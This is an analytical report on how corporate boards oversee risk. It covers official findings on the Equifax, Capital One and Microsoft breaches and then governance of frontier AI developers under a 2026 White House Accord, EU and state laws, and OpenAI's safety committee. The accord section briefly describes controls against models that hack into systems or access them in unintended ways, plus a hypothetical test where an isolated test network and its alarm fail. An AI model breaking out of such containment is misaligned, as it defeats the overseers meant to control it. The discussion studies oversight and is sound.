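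Lowry and colleagues have the better evidence on how expertise affects oversight, because they compared expert with non-expert directors, reported how many people held each view and sometimes heard both sides of the same relationship. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they suggest that companies with greater exposure to cyber risk may want to appoint an expert director, but they do not claim that every board needs one. For other companies, a specialist adviser who helps the board choose its CISO and interpret outside tests might provide much of the benefit without taking up a board seat.

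Neither team measured breaches, and the statistical studies of expert directors are too fragile to make up for this. Researchers could still test part of the dispute by giving directors the same CISO report with a serious omission, such as a year without a successful backup test, and seeing who notices. If non-experts with an adviser did as well as former CISOs, Proudfoot and Madnick's position would look much stronger. If most non-experts missed the omission and still rated their understanding as sufficient, the 73% in the NACD survey would be a reason for concern.

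## Breach investigations that examined the board

Official investigators start with a breach and work backwards, often using internal documents that researchers rarely see. At Equifax, Capital One and Microsoft, they found weaknesses that the companies could have fixed years earlier, but they published much less about what the directors knew. Capital One is the only one of the three where an official body found that the board had heard some of the warnings and failed to make managers act on them.

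### Equifax

In 2017 hackers stole personal information on about 148 million Americans from Equifax, which collects people's credit histories and sells reports on them to lenders. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) describes a 14-month investigation that drew on more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviews with three former IT employees. The committee's Republican staff concluded that the breach was "entirely preventable". Equifax replied that their report contained significant inaccuracies, according to Carrier Management (2018).

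Equifax's board appeared well prepared to oversee cyber risk. *Data Breach at Equifax*, a Harvard Business School case study (Srinivasan, Pitcher and Goldberg, 2017), notes that Equifax was the only one of the three main US credit bureaus with a separate technology committee responsible for monitoring cyber security. The committee's chair had been chief technology officer at four companies, including AOL Technologies and Merrill Lynch. Another of its five members had recently run Citrix, a networking software company. Both knew technology well, but the case study does not mention either running a security programme.

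On 6 March 2017, the non-profit behind Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, published a fix for a dangerous flaw. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax two days later. Equifax's security staff forwarded the warning to about 430 employees on 9 March, and company policy gave them 48 hours to install the fix. Nobody installed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. Hackers found the flaw there on 10 March and began collecting personal data in May.

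Two teams at Equifax scanned the company's systems for the flaw and found nothing. But Equifax had no complete list of its systems, and neither the security staff nor the executive in charge of IT for the disputes website knew that the site used Struts. If a director had asked in late March whether the company had dealt with the problem, an honest manager could have answered that the scans were clean. The director would have needed to also ask whether anyone had checked that the scans worked.

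In 2015, two years before the breach, Equifax's internal auditors found a backlog of 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities and no complete inventory of systems. They also found that nobody verified whether fixes had worked, and described the whole process as running on "the honor system". Many of these problems remained in 2017. Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018), a law firm's summary, adds that the company had turned down several internal requests for money to build an inventory.

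Independent assurance found the problem, but managers did not fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues do not establish whether the technology committee saw the 2015 audit. Either the directors saw it and failed to follow up, or the committee responsible for cyber security lacked one of the most useful documents on the subject.

Directors could also have learned about the problem from outside ratings, which give them a view that managers have not edited. In April 2017, Cyence, a company that estimates the cost of cyber risks, estimated a 50% chance of a breach at Equifax within a year and ranked its security second to last among 23 financial companies. Bitsight gave Equifax an F for application security and a D for patching. MSCI, which rates companies for investors, gave its privacy and data security a score of zero, partly because it saw no evidence of regular security audits. MSCI was at least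 partly wrong about that, since Equifax had audited its patching in 2015 and hired Deloitte for a security audit in 2016.

The other two credit bureaus make an interesting comparison:

| | Equifax | TransUnion | Experian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical patches | Under 2 days | Under 14 days | Under 15 days |
| Regular vulnerability scans | Monthly, and as needed | Weekly | Weekly |
| Complete inventory of systems | No | Yes | Yes |
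| Checks that patches were installed | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the three companies, Equifax had the strictest patching deadline and the only dedicated technology committee, yet its competitors had better controls. Three companies are far too few to show that such committees don't help. But a director who read only Equifax's patching policy would have thought the company unusually careful, when it could not tell which machines the policy applied to.

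### Equifax's reporting lines

Equifax's security chief reported to the chief legal officer, an arrangement that only about 8% of companies used. The company adopted it after a personal conflict in 2005 between the security chief and the chief information officer. The chief legal officer in 2017 had no background in IT or security, but he represented security at the chief executive's quarterly leadership meetings, which the security chief did not generally attend.

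Security staff decided which fixes the company needed, but only IT staff could install them, and the security chief had no authority over IT staff. House investigators said this created an "accountability gap". The two groups had met monthly since 2016 and discussed the patching problems, but did not solve them in time.

The Equifax case complicates the usual argument for moving security chiefs out of the IT department. Equifax had done that, so its chief information officer could not suppress the security chief's reports. But the move gave the security chief no authority over IT and no regular access to the chief executive. A similar company might do better with a security chief who reports to the chief information officer and also meets directors privately, although a single breach is not enough evidence to be sure.

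Equifax's chief executive, Richard Smith, told Congress that one employee had failed to forward the warning about Struts. Graeme Payne, the executive who believed Smith meant him, said that a company had a problem if its process relied on a senior vice president forwarding every alert. Payne's explanation fits the audit better. Equifax had also let a security certificate expire on a device that inspected traffic to the disputes website, so the device could not inspect that traffic for 19 months. An internal record had noted missing certificates in January 2017. When staff renewed the expired certificate on 29 July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once.

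Smith heard about that traffic on 31 July and learned on 15 August that the hackers had stolen personal data. He told the lead director on 22 August, 24 days after the discovery, and the full board heard on 24 and 25 August. Equifax announced the breach on 7 September. The delay kept the directors out of the first three weeks of planning for the response, though it did not cause the theft, because staff had taken the website offline by 30 July. The response went badly, and at one point Equifax used its official Twitter account to send consumers to an imitation of its help site.

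The security chief, the chief information officer and Smith all left that September. In October the board added Scott McGregor, a former chief executive of the chip maker Broadcom, citing his experience in cyber security. Equifax later said that its CISO had developed measures to help directors understand the company's security. These may well be useful, but directors who rely on them risk judging the CISO's work by the CISO's own measures.

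### Capital One

In 2019 a hacker obtained personal information on about 106 million customers and applicants of the US bank Capital One. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, fined the bank $80 million the following year. The OCC (2020) said it imposed the fine because the bank had not set up effective ways to assess the risks before it moved much of its IT to the cloud, and had not corrected the deficiencies in time. Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) dates the risk assessment failure to 2015.

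According to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*, the regulator also found that internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses in the bank's cloud systems and did not effectively report others they identified to the board's audit committee. The regulator found that when the auditors did raise certain concerns, the board failed to take effective action to hold managers accountable.

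These findings suggest that directors may not act even when they are told the truth. They also show that independent auditors can still do a poor job. Independence protects auditors from pressure but does not give them technical knowledge, and Capital One's auditors may have known too little about cloud computing, which was fairly new to large banks in 2015.

Capital One was also large enough that the Dodd-Frank Act required it to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. Like JPMorgan Chase, it had both and still managed a major risk badly.

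The evidence against Capital One's board is official but limited. The company agreed to a consent order, a type of settlement, so the regulator did not have to prove its findings at a hearing. The regulator described the concerns that reached the board only as relating to certain gaps and weaknesses in internal controls, so outsiders cannot tell whether acting on those concerns would have stopped the attack.

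Capital One, not its directors, paid the fine, which came to about 75 cents for each person affected. The work that followed may have been the more demanding penalty for the board. CIO Dive reported that the Federal Reserve gave directors 90 days to submit a written plan for improving the bank's risk management and its protection of customer data. The OCC later released the bank from its order, which suggests the bank made the required corrections. Because it made them under a regulator's supervision, it is hard to tell what the board would have done by itself.

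### Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) covers a theft of email by hackers linked to the Chinese government. The review board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government. The hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

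The attackers used a stolen signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a login was genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after a large cloud outage, and had not finished the system that would replace them automatically. Nothing alerted staff that an old key still worked. A separate error allowed a key for consumer accounts to open business and government accounts too.

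The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, through an alert it had built using detailed logs that it paid extra for. By the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. It based this partly on a comparison with other cloud companies. Google, for instance, had rebuilt its login systems after a 2009 attack that investigators linked to the same group. It replaced keys automatically where possible and recorded many of the login tokens it issued so that it could recognise forgeries. The comparison strengthens the criticism because competitors had already adopted protections that Microsoft lacked, although much of the information about those protections came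 from the competitors themselves.

The panel did not report what Microsoft's directors had heard about the old keys, so its findings are not evidence that the directors ignored a warning. But it urged the chief executive and the board to publish a plan for security reforms, with deadlines, and to hold leaders at every level accountable for carrying it out. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new features until it had made substantial improvements. An engineering team could hardly make that decision alone, since it might reduce sales.

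The panel also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an essential part of the explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the panel. Directors who relied on the published explanation in those months would have been misinformed, as customers were.

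Microsoft had started a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In May 2024 it announced that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. It also appointed deputy CISOs to work with engineering teams, and said senior executives would review progress every week and the board every quarter. Joyce (2024), a member of the panel, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft had made a significant effort to replace outdated technology and improve basic security.

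The pay change gives executives a personal reason to care about security, but its value depends on who sets the milestones and who checks them. A team can report that it has moved 95% of its keys to a new system even though the most important ones are among the remaining 5%. The board would need someone outside that team to check the claim.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had broken into its corporate email. The Cyber Safety Review Board took this as a further sign of weak governance. The incident came too soon to be evidence against the new programme, which was only a few months old.

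### A more recent case

The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025, ending their investigation of Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. That investigation might have provided a more recent cyber case. The Delaware court's August 2026 ruling on Boeing is about an aircraft accident, but the judge had detailed evidence of what information reached the directors.

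The safety reports that Boeing's directors received were mostly too general to reveal the missing bolts. Similarly, a board could read every quarter about a shortage of security engineers and never learn that one website lacks a patch. No board can track every bolt or patch, but it can ask whether the company has a reliable way to notice when one is missing.

### Warnings without repairs

| Case | Committee | Expertise | Reporting line | Assurance | Point of failure |
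|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | Technology committee that covered security | Chair was a former technology chief | Security chief to legal officer | Internal audit found the patching problems in 2015 | Managers left known problems unfixed |
| Capital One, 2019 | Audit committee, and a risk committee required by law | No published finding | No published finding on the security chief | Internal audit missed some weaknesses and under-reported others | Board did not make managers act on some concerns |
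| Microsoft, 2023 | No published finding | No published finding | No published finding | No published finding on internal audit | Company put off replacing old keys |
| Boeing, 2024 | Safety committee | Commitment to at least three directors with relevant experience | Internal safety organisation to the committee | Nobody inspected the repair | Workers did not record removing the bolts |

Equifax, Microsoft and Capital One were slow to finish repairs. Equifax's auditors described the patching problems two years before the breach, and Microsoft's old key still worked two years after it was due to be retired. Capital One did not correct its deficiencies in time. Similarly, Marriott's directors heard that repairs to Starwood's systems were under way, then waited a year for another update.

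A board can look for overdue repairs without much technical knowledge. It could ask for a list of every serious audit finding more than a year old, with the name of the executive responsible and proof from someone else that any completed repair works. An accurate list at Equifax in early 2017 would have included the missing inventory and the unverified patches. This partly supports Proudfoot and Madnick's view that directors without security expertise can supervise a security programme. But Capital One's directors heard about some problems and still did too little. Boards may also need to penalise delay, for example by refusing to let a bank move more systems to the cloud until it has fixed the ones already there.

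Such a list also works only if auditors find the problems. It would not have helped with the weaknesses that Capital One's auditors missed, but an expert director might have been more likely to notice that the audits were too shallow. Equifax had directors with technology backgrounds and was breached anyway, so such expertise is not enough, but the case cannot show whether it reduces the risk.

### Why failures are poor evidence

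Investigators study companies after something has gone wrong, so they rarely learn how common the same faults are elsewhere. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 companies have serious audit findings that have been unresolved for more than a year. Hackers break into 20 of the companies, and 16 of those have such findings. That is 80% of the breached companies and 80% of all the companies, so in this invented example the unresolved findings make no difference to the risk. An investigator who saw only the breached companies might well blame the findings for the breaches.

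The important warning is also easy to pick out in hindsight. The Struts flaw was one of several items on a list of necessary patches at Equifax's monthly threat meeting in March 2017, and the company already had a large backlog. Cyence's estimate, though alarming, still implied an even chance that Equifax would get through the year without a breach, in which case few people would remember the estimate.

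Some of the criticism is stronger because it relies on standards that existed before the attacks. Equifax had classed the Struts patch as critical and set a 48-hour deadline. Microsoft had chosen the date for retiring its key, and its competitors already had stronger protections. It is fair to say that both companies fell short of what they or others in their industry considered necessary, but much harder to say that a better board would have changed the outcome, especially as the published findings on Equifax and Microsoft contain little about what directors knew before the breaches.

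Nobody keeps a comparable record of breaches that boards prevented. On 14 March 2017, Equifax installed filters against the Struts attack, and they blocked a significant number of attempts that day. If the company had installed them a week earlier and they had stopped every attempt, Congress would probably never have read the 2015 audit, and Equifax's technology committee might have seemed effective.

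## Laws and pledges that assign AI safety to boards

Equifax and Capital One each had a board committee responsible for cyber risk when they were breached. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 have each promised to appoint a committee for AI safety. The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no stated penalty. The EU and three US states have binding laws on frontier AI, which could make it riskier for directors to ignore a warning.

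### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.

The commitments fit on one page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of them. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits. The first layer is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls cover cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal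 team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

Suppose a developer tests its models' hacking skills on computers that are supposed to have no internet connection. Engineers block the connection and set an alarm for any attempt to get around the block. The internal team checks all 40 test computers and finds that two can still reach the internet. An outside evaluator chooses some computers itself, tries to connect from them, and discovers that the alarm does not work. The board committee receives both reports, asks the head of research when the problems will be fixed,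 and has the evaluator repeat the test after the repairs.

### Borrowed from auditing

Someone who has worked in a large company's finance or security department would recognise this arrangement:

| The accord | Cyber security | Financial reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Login rules and software updates | Approvals for payments |
| Internal checking team | Security risk team and internal audit | Internal audit |
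| External auditor or evaluator | Outside security assessor | Audit firm |
| Independent board committee | Usually the audit committee | Audit committee |

The accord includes two of the four board practices, a direct reporting line and independent assurance. It also requires an independent committee, which comes close to the third practice, but a company could give the job to its existing audit committee rather than create a separate one. It does not require the fourth, an expert director. The cyber rules require neither a separate committee nor an expert director, so on paper the accord goes further.

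The duty to get problems fixed may be the most useful part. Equifax's managers left many of the auditors' findings unfixed, and a committee that took this duty seriously would have had to ask about those findings again.

The accord does less to keep the internal team independent. In the three lines model, internal auditors do not give assurance on their own work. The accord's team must check the controls and make sure that problems are fixed. If it makes the fixes itself, it will later be judging its own work. The accord also does not require the team to be independent of the executives who build and sell the models, although the team can report to the committee.

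Financial auditing also has rules that the accord lacks. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act made the audit committees of listed companies responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing their outside auditors. It also banned audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect the auditors' work. Under the accord, a manager such as the head of research could choose the evaluator, negotiate the fee and decide what the evaluator may examine, all before the committee receives the report.

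### The deadlines

The September accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up the internal team that checks the controls | December 2026 |
| Choose an outside auditor | December 2026 |
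| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for building the technical controls | December 2026 |
| Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into force | January 2027 |
| Aim to convene the independent board committee, which will check whether the company is keeping its promises | January 2027 |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the roadmaps should cover cyber security and biosecurity, and that each company should publish a process for stopping models from getting into systems in unexpected ways.

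Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, because in February 2027 a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor and the date of its committee meeting.

But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December 2026, receive the first report in 2028 and still have met every deadline. The committee meeting is also the one commitment that a company need only "aim" to meet.

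The committees will probably have little to review at their first meetings. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month to test the controls, and the company might not finish its minimum standards until the day of the meeting. Directors are more likely to see plans and job titles than test results. That is reasonable for a first meeting, but the meeting would not be evidence that the company's controls work.

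### Who audits the auditors?

The most detailed criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who may carry out assessments, what makes assessors independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give an evaluator months of access to its models and internal records, while the other pays the firm that designed its controls to look at a few of them.

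Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties to developers, published methods, and independent checks on the quality of their work. Reports should state what the assessor did not assess, so that customers do not mistake a favourable opinion on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules favouring accredited firms would probably bring it business. Another auditor makes a similar argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and acknowledges a commercial interest, since a credible market also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

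The problem is real, even though both have an obvious interest. A developer that pays for its own audit has a reason to choose a lenient auditor, and a strict one may lose the work. Independence alone is not enough either, as Capital One's internal audits showed. Desai acknowledges that AI audits need the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. A rule that let only accredited audit firms do this work could exclude some of the people who understand the models best.

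A board could deal with part of this without waiting for new rules. The committee itself could choose the evaluator, approve the scope of the evaluation, and meet the evaluator without managers present, as audit committees do with financial auditors. The accord allows these steps but does not require them.

### Is self-regulation enough?

Some critics think better audits would not be enough. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Pascal argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm, because the American public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. The center researches technology and does not sell audits, so Pascal has less of a commercial interest than Desai. But "only"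 is too strong, since nobody has shown that voluntary board committees never help. Pascal's point about who bears the consequences is harder to answer, because an independent director still works for the company, and a committee could work conscientiously while accepting risks that outsiders would refuse.

Trump called his voluntary AI safety agreement "morally binding". Safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

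Even supporters of self-regulation have reservations about the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary standards to regulation, so a favourable view is to be expected.

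The companies present the accord as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as something "the whole industry could come to" and said it would not be the only thing the companies do (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). He also said it should give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust through safety.

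The accord's supporters disagreed about how much it had achieved, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

There is a decent practical case for the accord. Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers earlier legislative proposals obsolete because the technology has advanced. Six companies can agree on a page of commitments much faster than Congress can pass a law. A law written now might require tests that are useless in two years, while the companies have promised to meet regularly to update their standards.

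Trump's argument for self-policing is weaker. He said it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex, but the accord relies on outside auditors and on directors who do not work at the company. If the models are too complex for regulators to examine, part-time directors seem unlikely to do better.

The accord raises the possibility of turning its commitments into law "over time", but there is some reason to be sceptical. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained earlier voluntary commitments from AI companies, including internal and external testing. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to follow them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has not passed such a law, and the companies have signed another voluntary pledge.

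### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The act places these duties on the company without giving its board a specific role, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does assign one to the board. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the act, while those that do not sign must show compliance another way.

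Under the code, a developer divides responsibility for systemic risk among its board, executives, operating teams and any internal or external auditors. The code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate. In this arrangement, a board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, oversees how the company manages systemic risk. Executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and cannot also run the business that creates the risk. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, provides assurance.

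This is almost exactly the three lines model with a board committee on top. It is more precise than the accord because it separates the executive who monitors the risk from those who profit from taking it. It also requires directors and top executives to oversee whether the people responsible for safety get enough staff, money and computing power. A safety team that cannot get time on the company's chips may be unable to test a model properly before its release.

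The code is more flexible, letting a developer give oversight to "another suitable independent body", such as a council, instead of the board, and adapt the arrangement to its own structure. That may suit companies with unusual ownership, but a council that cannot dismiss the chief executive has less power than a board. The code does not require an expert director either.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these provisions, and Meta refused to sign. A year later, Meta promised the White House a board committee much like the one the code describes, but no regulator enforces that pledge. By contrast, breaches of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines in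 August 2026.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow it. The law does not require a board committee, so a developer can decide whether its directors have a role.

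SB 53 mentions directors in its protections for whistleblowers. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers and violations of the law. At least once a quarter, they must share those reports, and their responses, with their officers and directors. If an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share that report with that director.

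This reporting process gives the board a source of information other than managers. An engineer who believes that the company skipped a safety test can send a report, and the directors should hear about it within about three months. Neither Equifax's security chief nor its patching team had a comparable legal route to the board. But the law does not require directors to investigate, and a summary written by managers could make a serious complaint look routine.

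SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework says a board committee will review every new model before release, but the company releases one without that review, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer could therefore make its promises under the accord enforceable by copying them into its framework. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promises only "appropriate oversight" is much less likely to violate that promise.

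New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report most such incidents. Both laws put these duties on the company, and neither requires a board safety committee.

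Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. The accord sets no start date for its voluntary audits, so a company that delays could end up completing its first audit because Illinois requires it. Whatever the law expects of directors, annual audits would help them see which problems the company had not fixed, because they could compare each year's findings with the last.

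### How statutes could strengthen the oversight duty

These laws could matter more to directors through lawsuits than through fines. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that. But shareholders who sue over Delaware's oversight duty can seek compensation for the company's losses, and that compensation may be far larger than the fine, as it was in Boeing's settlement over the 737 MAX.

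Delaware's courts have enforced the duty mainly where a company broke the law, which weakened the cases brought by shareholders of Marriott and SolarWinds. Shareholders would have the same difficulty with the accord, since breaking it is not against the law. But a company that ignores its published framework violates SB 53, and directors who knowingly let this continue can't easily defend it as a business judgement.

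Suppose an auditor reports in March 2028 that a developer released a model without running a test it had promised in its framework. The board committee reads the report and does nothing. In September the developer releases another model without the test, and that model causes an expensive accident. Shareholders would have evidence that the developer broke the law and that the directors had received a written warning, which is much more than the shareholders of SolarWinds had.

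The accord is not law, but it could still help such a suit. If auditors report directly to a committee, its members will find it harder to argue, as SolarWinds' directors could, that they did not know about a problem. Directors would also struggle to argue that AI safety is a minor matter for these companies. According to Basu, Anthropic, for example, warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

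However, shareholders would still have to show bad faith. If the committee in the example had ordered a repair and managers had been slow to finish it, the directors would probably win, as Marriott's did. The state laws also let developers decide much of what goes in their frameworks, so a reckless decision might not break any promise and therefore might not break the law. The duty comes from Delaware law, but SpaceX reincorporated in Texas in 2024.

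## How the boards of frontier AI developers are built

The White House Accord calls for the same kind of committee at six companies whose boards differ a great deal. OpenAI has had a board safety committee since 2024, and agreements with two state attorneys general recognise its power to stop a release. Anthropic relies more on an unusual arrangement in which a trust with no financial stake in the company picks most of its directors. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have more conventional boards, where the nearest equivalent to a safety committee is usually an audit committee. Whether any of these bodies can restrain management depends on who its members are, who chose them, what information they receive and what they have the power to stop.

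### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, when the company had just begun training a new frontier model. The committee had nine members (OpenAI, 2024). Four were directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five were employees, such as the chief scientist and the head of security, so six of the nine worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

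Such a group can be useful because the employees knew the models far better than any outside director did. But Altman was helping to oversee decisions he was also responsible for making.

In September 2024, after a review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent committee of four directors, with no OpenAI executives. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

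OpenAI's committee would receive briefings from managers on safety tests before major releases and hear regularly from the safety and security teams. The committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. OpenAI had a dedicated committee, a director who understood AI, another who understood security, and some direct contact with specialist staff. Few companies have as many of these practices in place for cyber risk. Independent assurance was the weakest of the four practices, since OpenAI promised only to "explore more opportunities" for outside testing.

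### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits in their states, could have objected to the restructuring, which let them bargain over safety.

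The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee within the foundation. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

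The OpenAI foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's, but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings. The chair also receives all the information regularly given to the company's directors, plus anything else they see about AI safety and security. Equifax's technology committee may never have seen the 2015 audit of the company's patching. OpenAI's committee chair should see a comparable document if it reaches the company's board, but this right doesn't cover reports that managers never send to that board.

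OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only the company's mission when they deal with safety and security. Suppose a three-month delay would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales and make a serious accident somewhat less likely. Directors of an ordinary company could weigh the lost sales against the lower risk, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the lost sales. They could still disagree about whether to delay. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead.

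What counts as a safety and security issue also matters. OpenAI has not published the contract with the committee or explained how it interprets the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers at two advocacy groups who considered the restructuring a major loss for the public. The memorandum explicitly mentions halting releases, but whether the committee can also stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company may depend on the contract's wording.

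Unlike the accord, the memorandum is enforceable. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent and must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. But the agreement covers only the two parties, so the public depends on the attorney general to notice a breach and act on it.

### Who decides on a release first

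The committee comes last in OpenAI's published procedure. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, defines such harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Suppose tests suggest a new OpenAI model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Employees report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel judges whether the model has crossed the policy's "High" threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

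The chief executive or a designate appoints the panel's members and chair, mostly for one-year terms, and can make decisions without consulting the panel. The panel is therefore part of the second line in the three lines model, and only the board committee is independent of management.

Under this procedure, the chief executive's decision stands if the committee does nothing. To stop a launch, directors have to notice a problem and object, perhaps a few days before the date that hundreds of people have been preparing for. An approval right is stronger, because managers cannot go ahead until the directors agree. The memorandum describes this right as consistent with existing practice, so the committee may have had more power than the published procedure gave it.

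Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and Kolter recalled no pushback. These delays are examples of substantive oversight because the committee changed what managers did.

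The testimony leaves out too much to show how strict the committee is. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee requested the delays. A two-day delay to finish a report and a two-month delay to repair a safeguard would both fit the testimony. The lack of pushback might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed.

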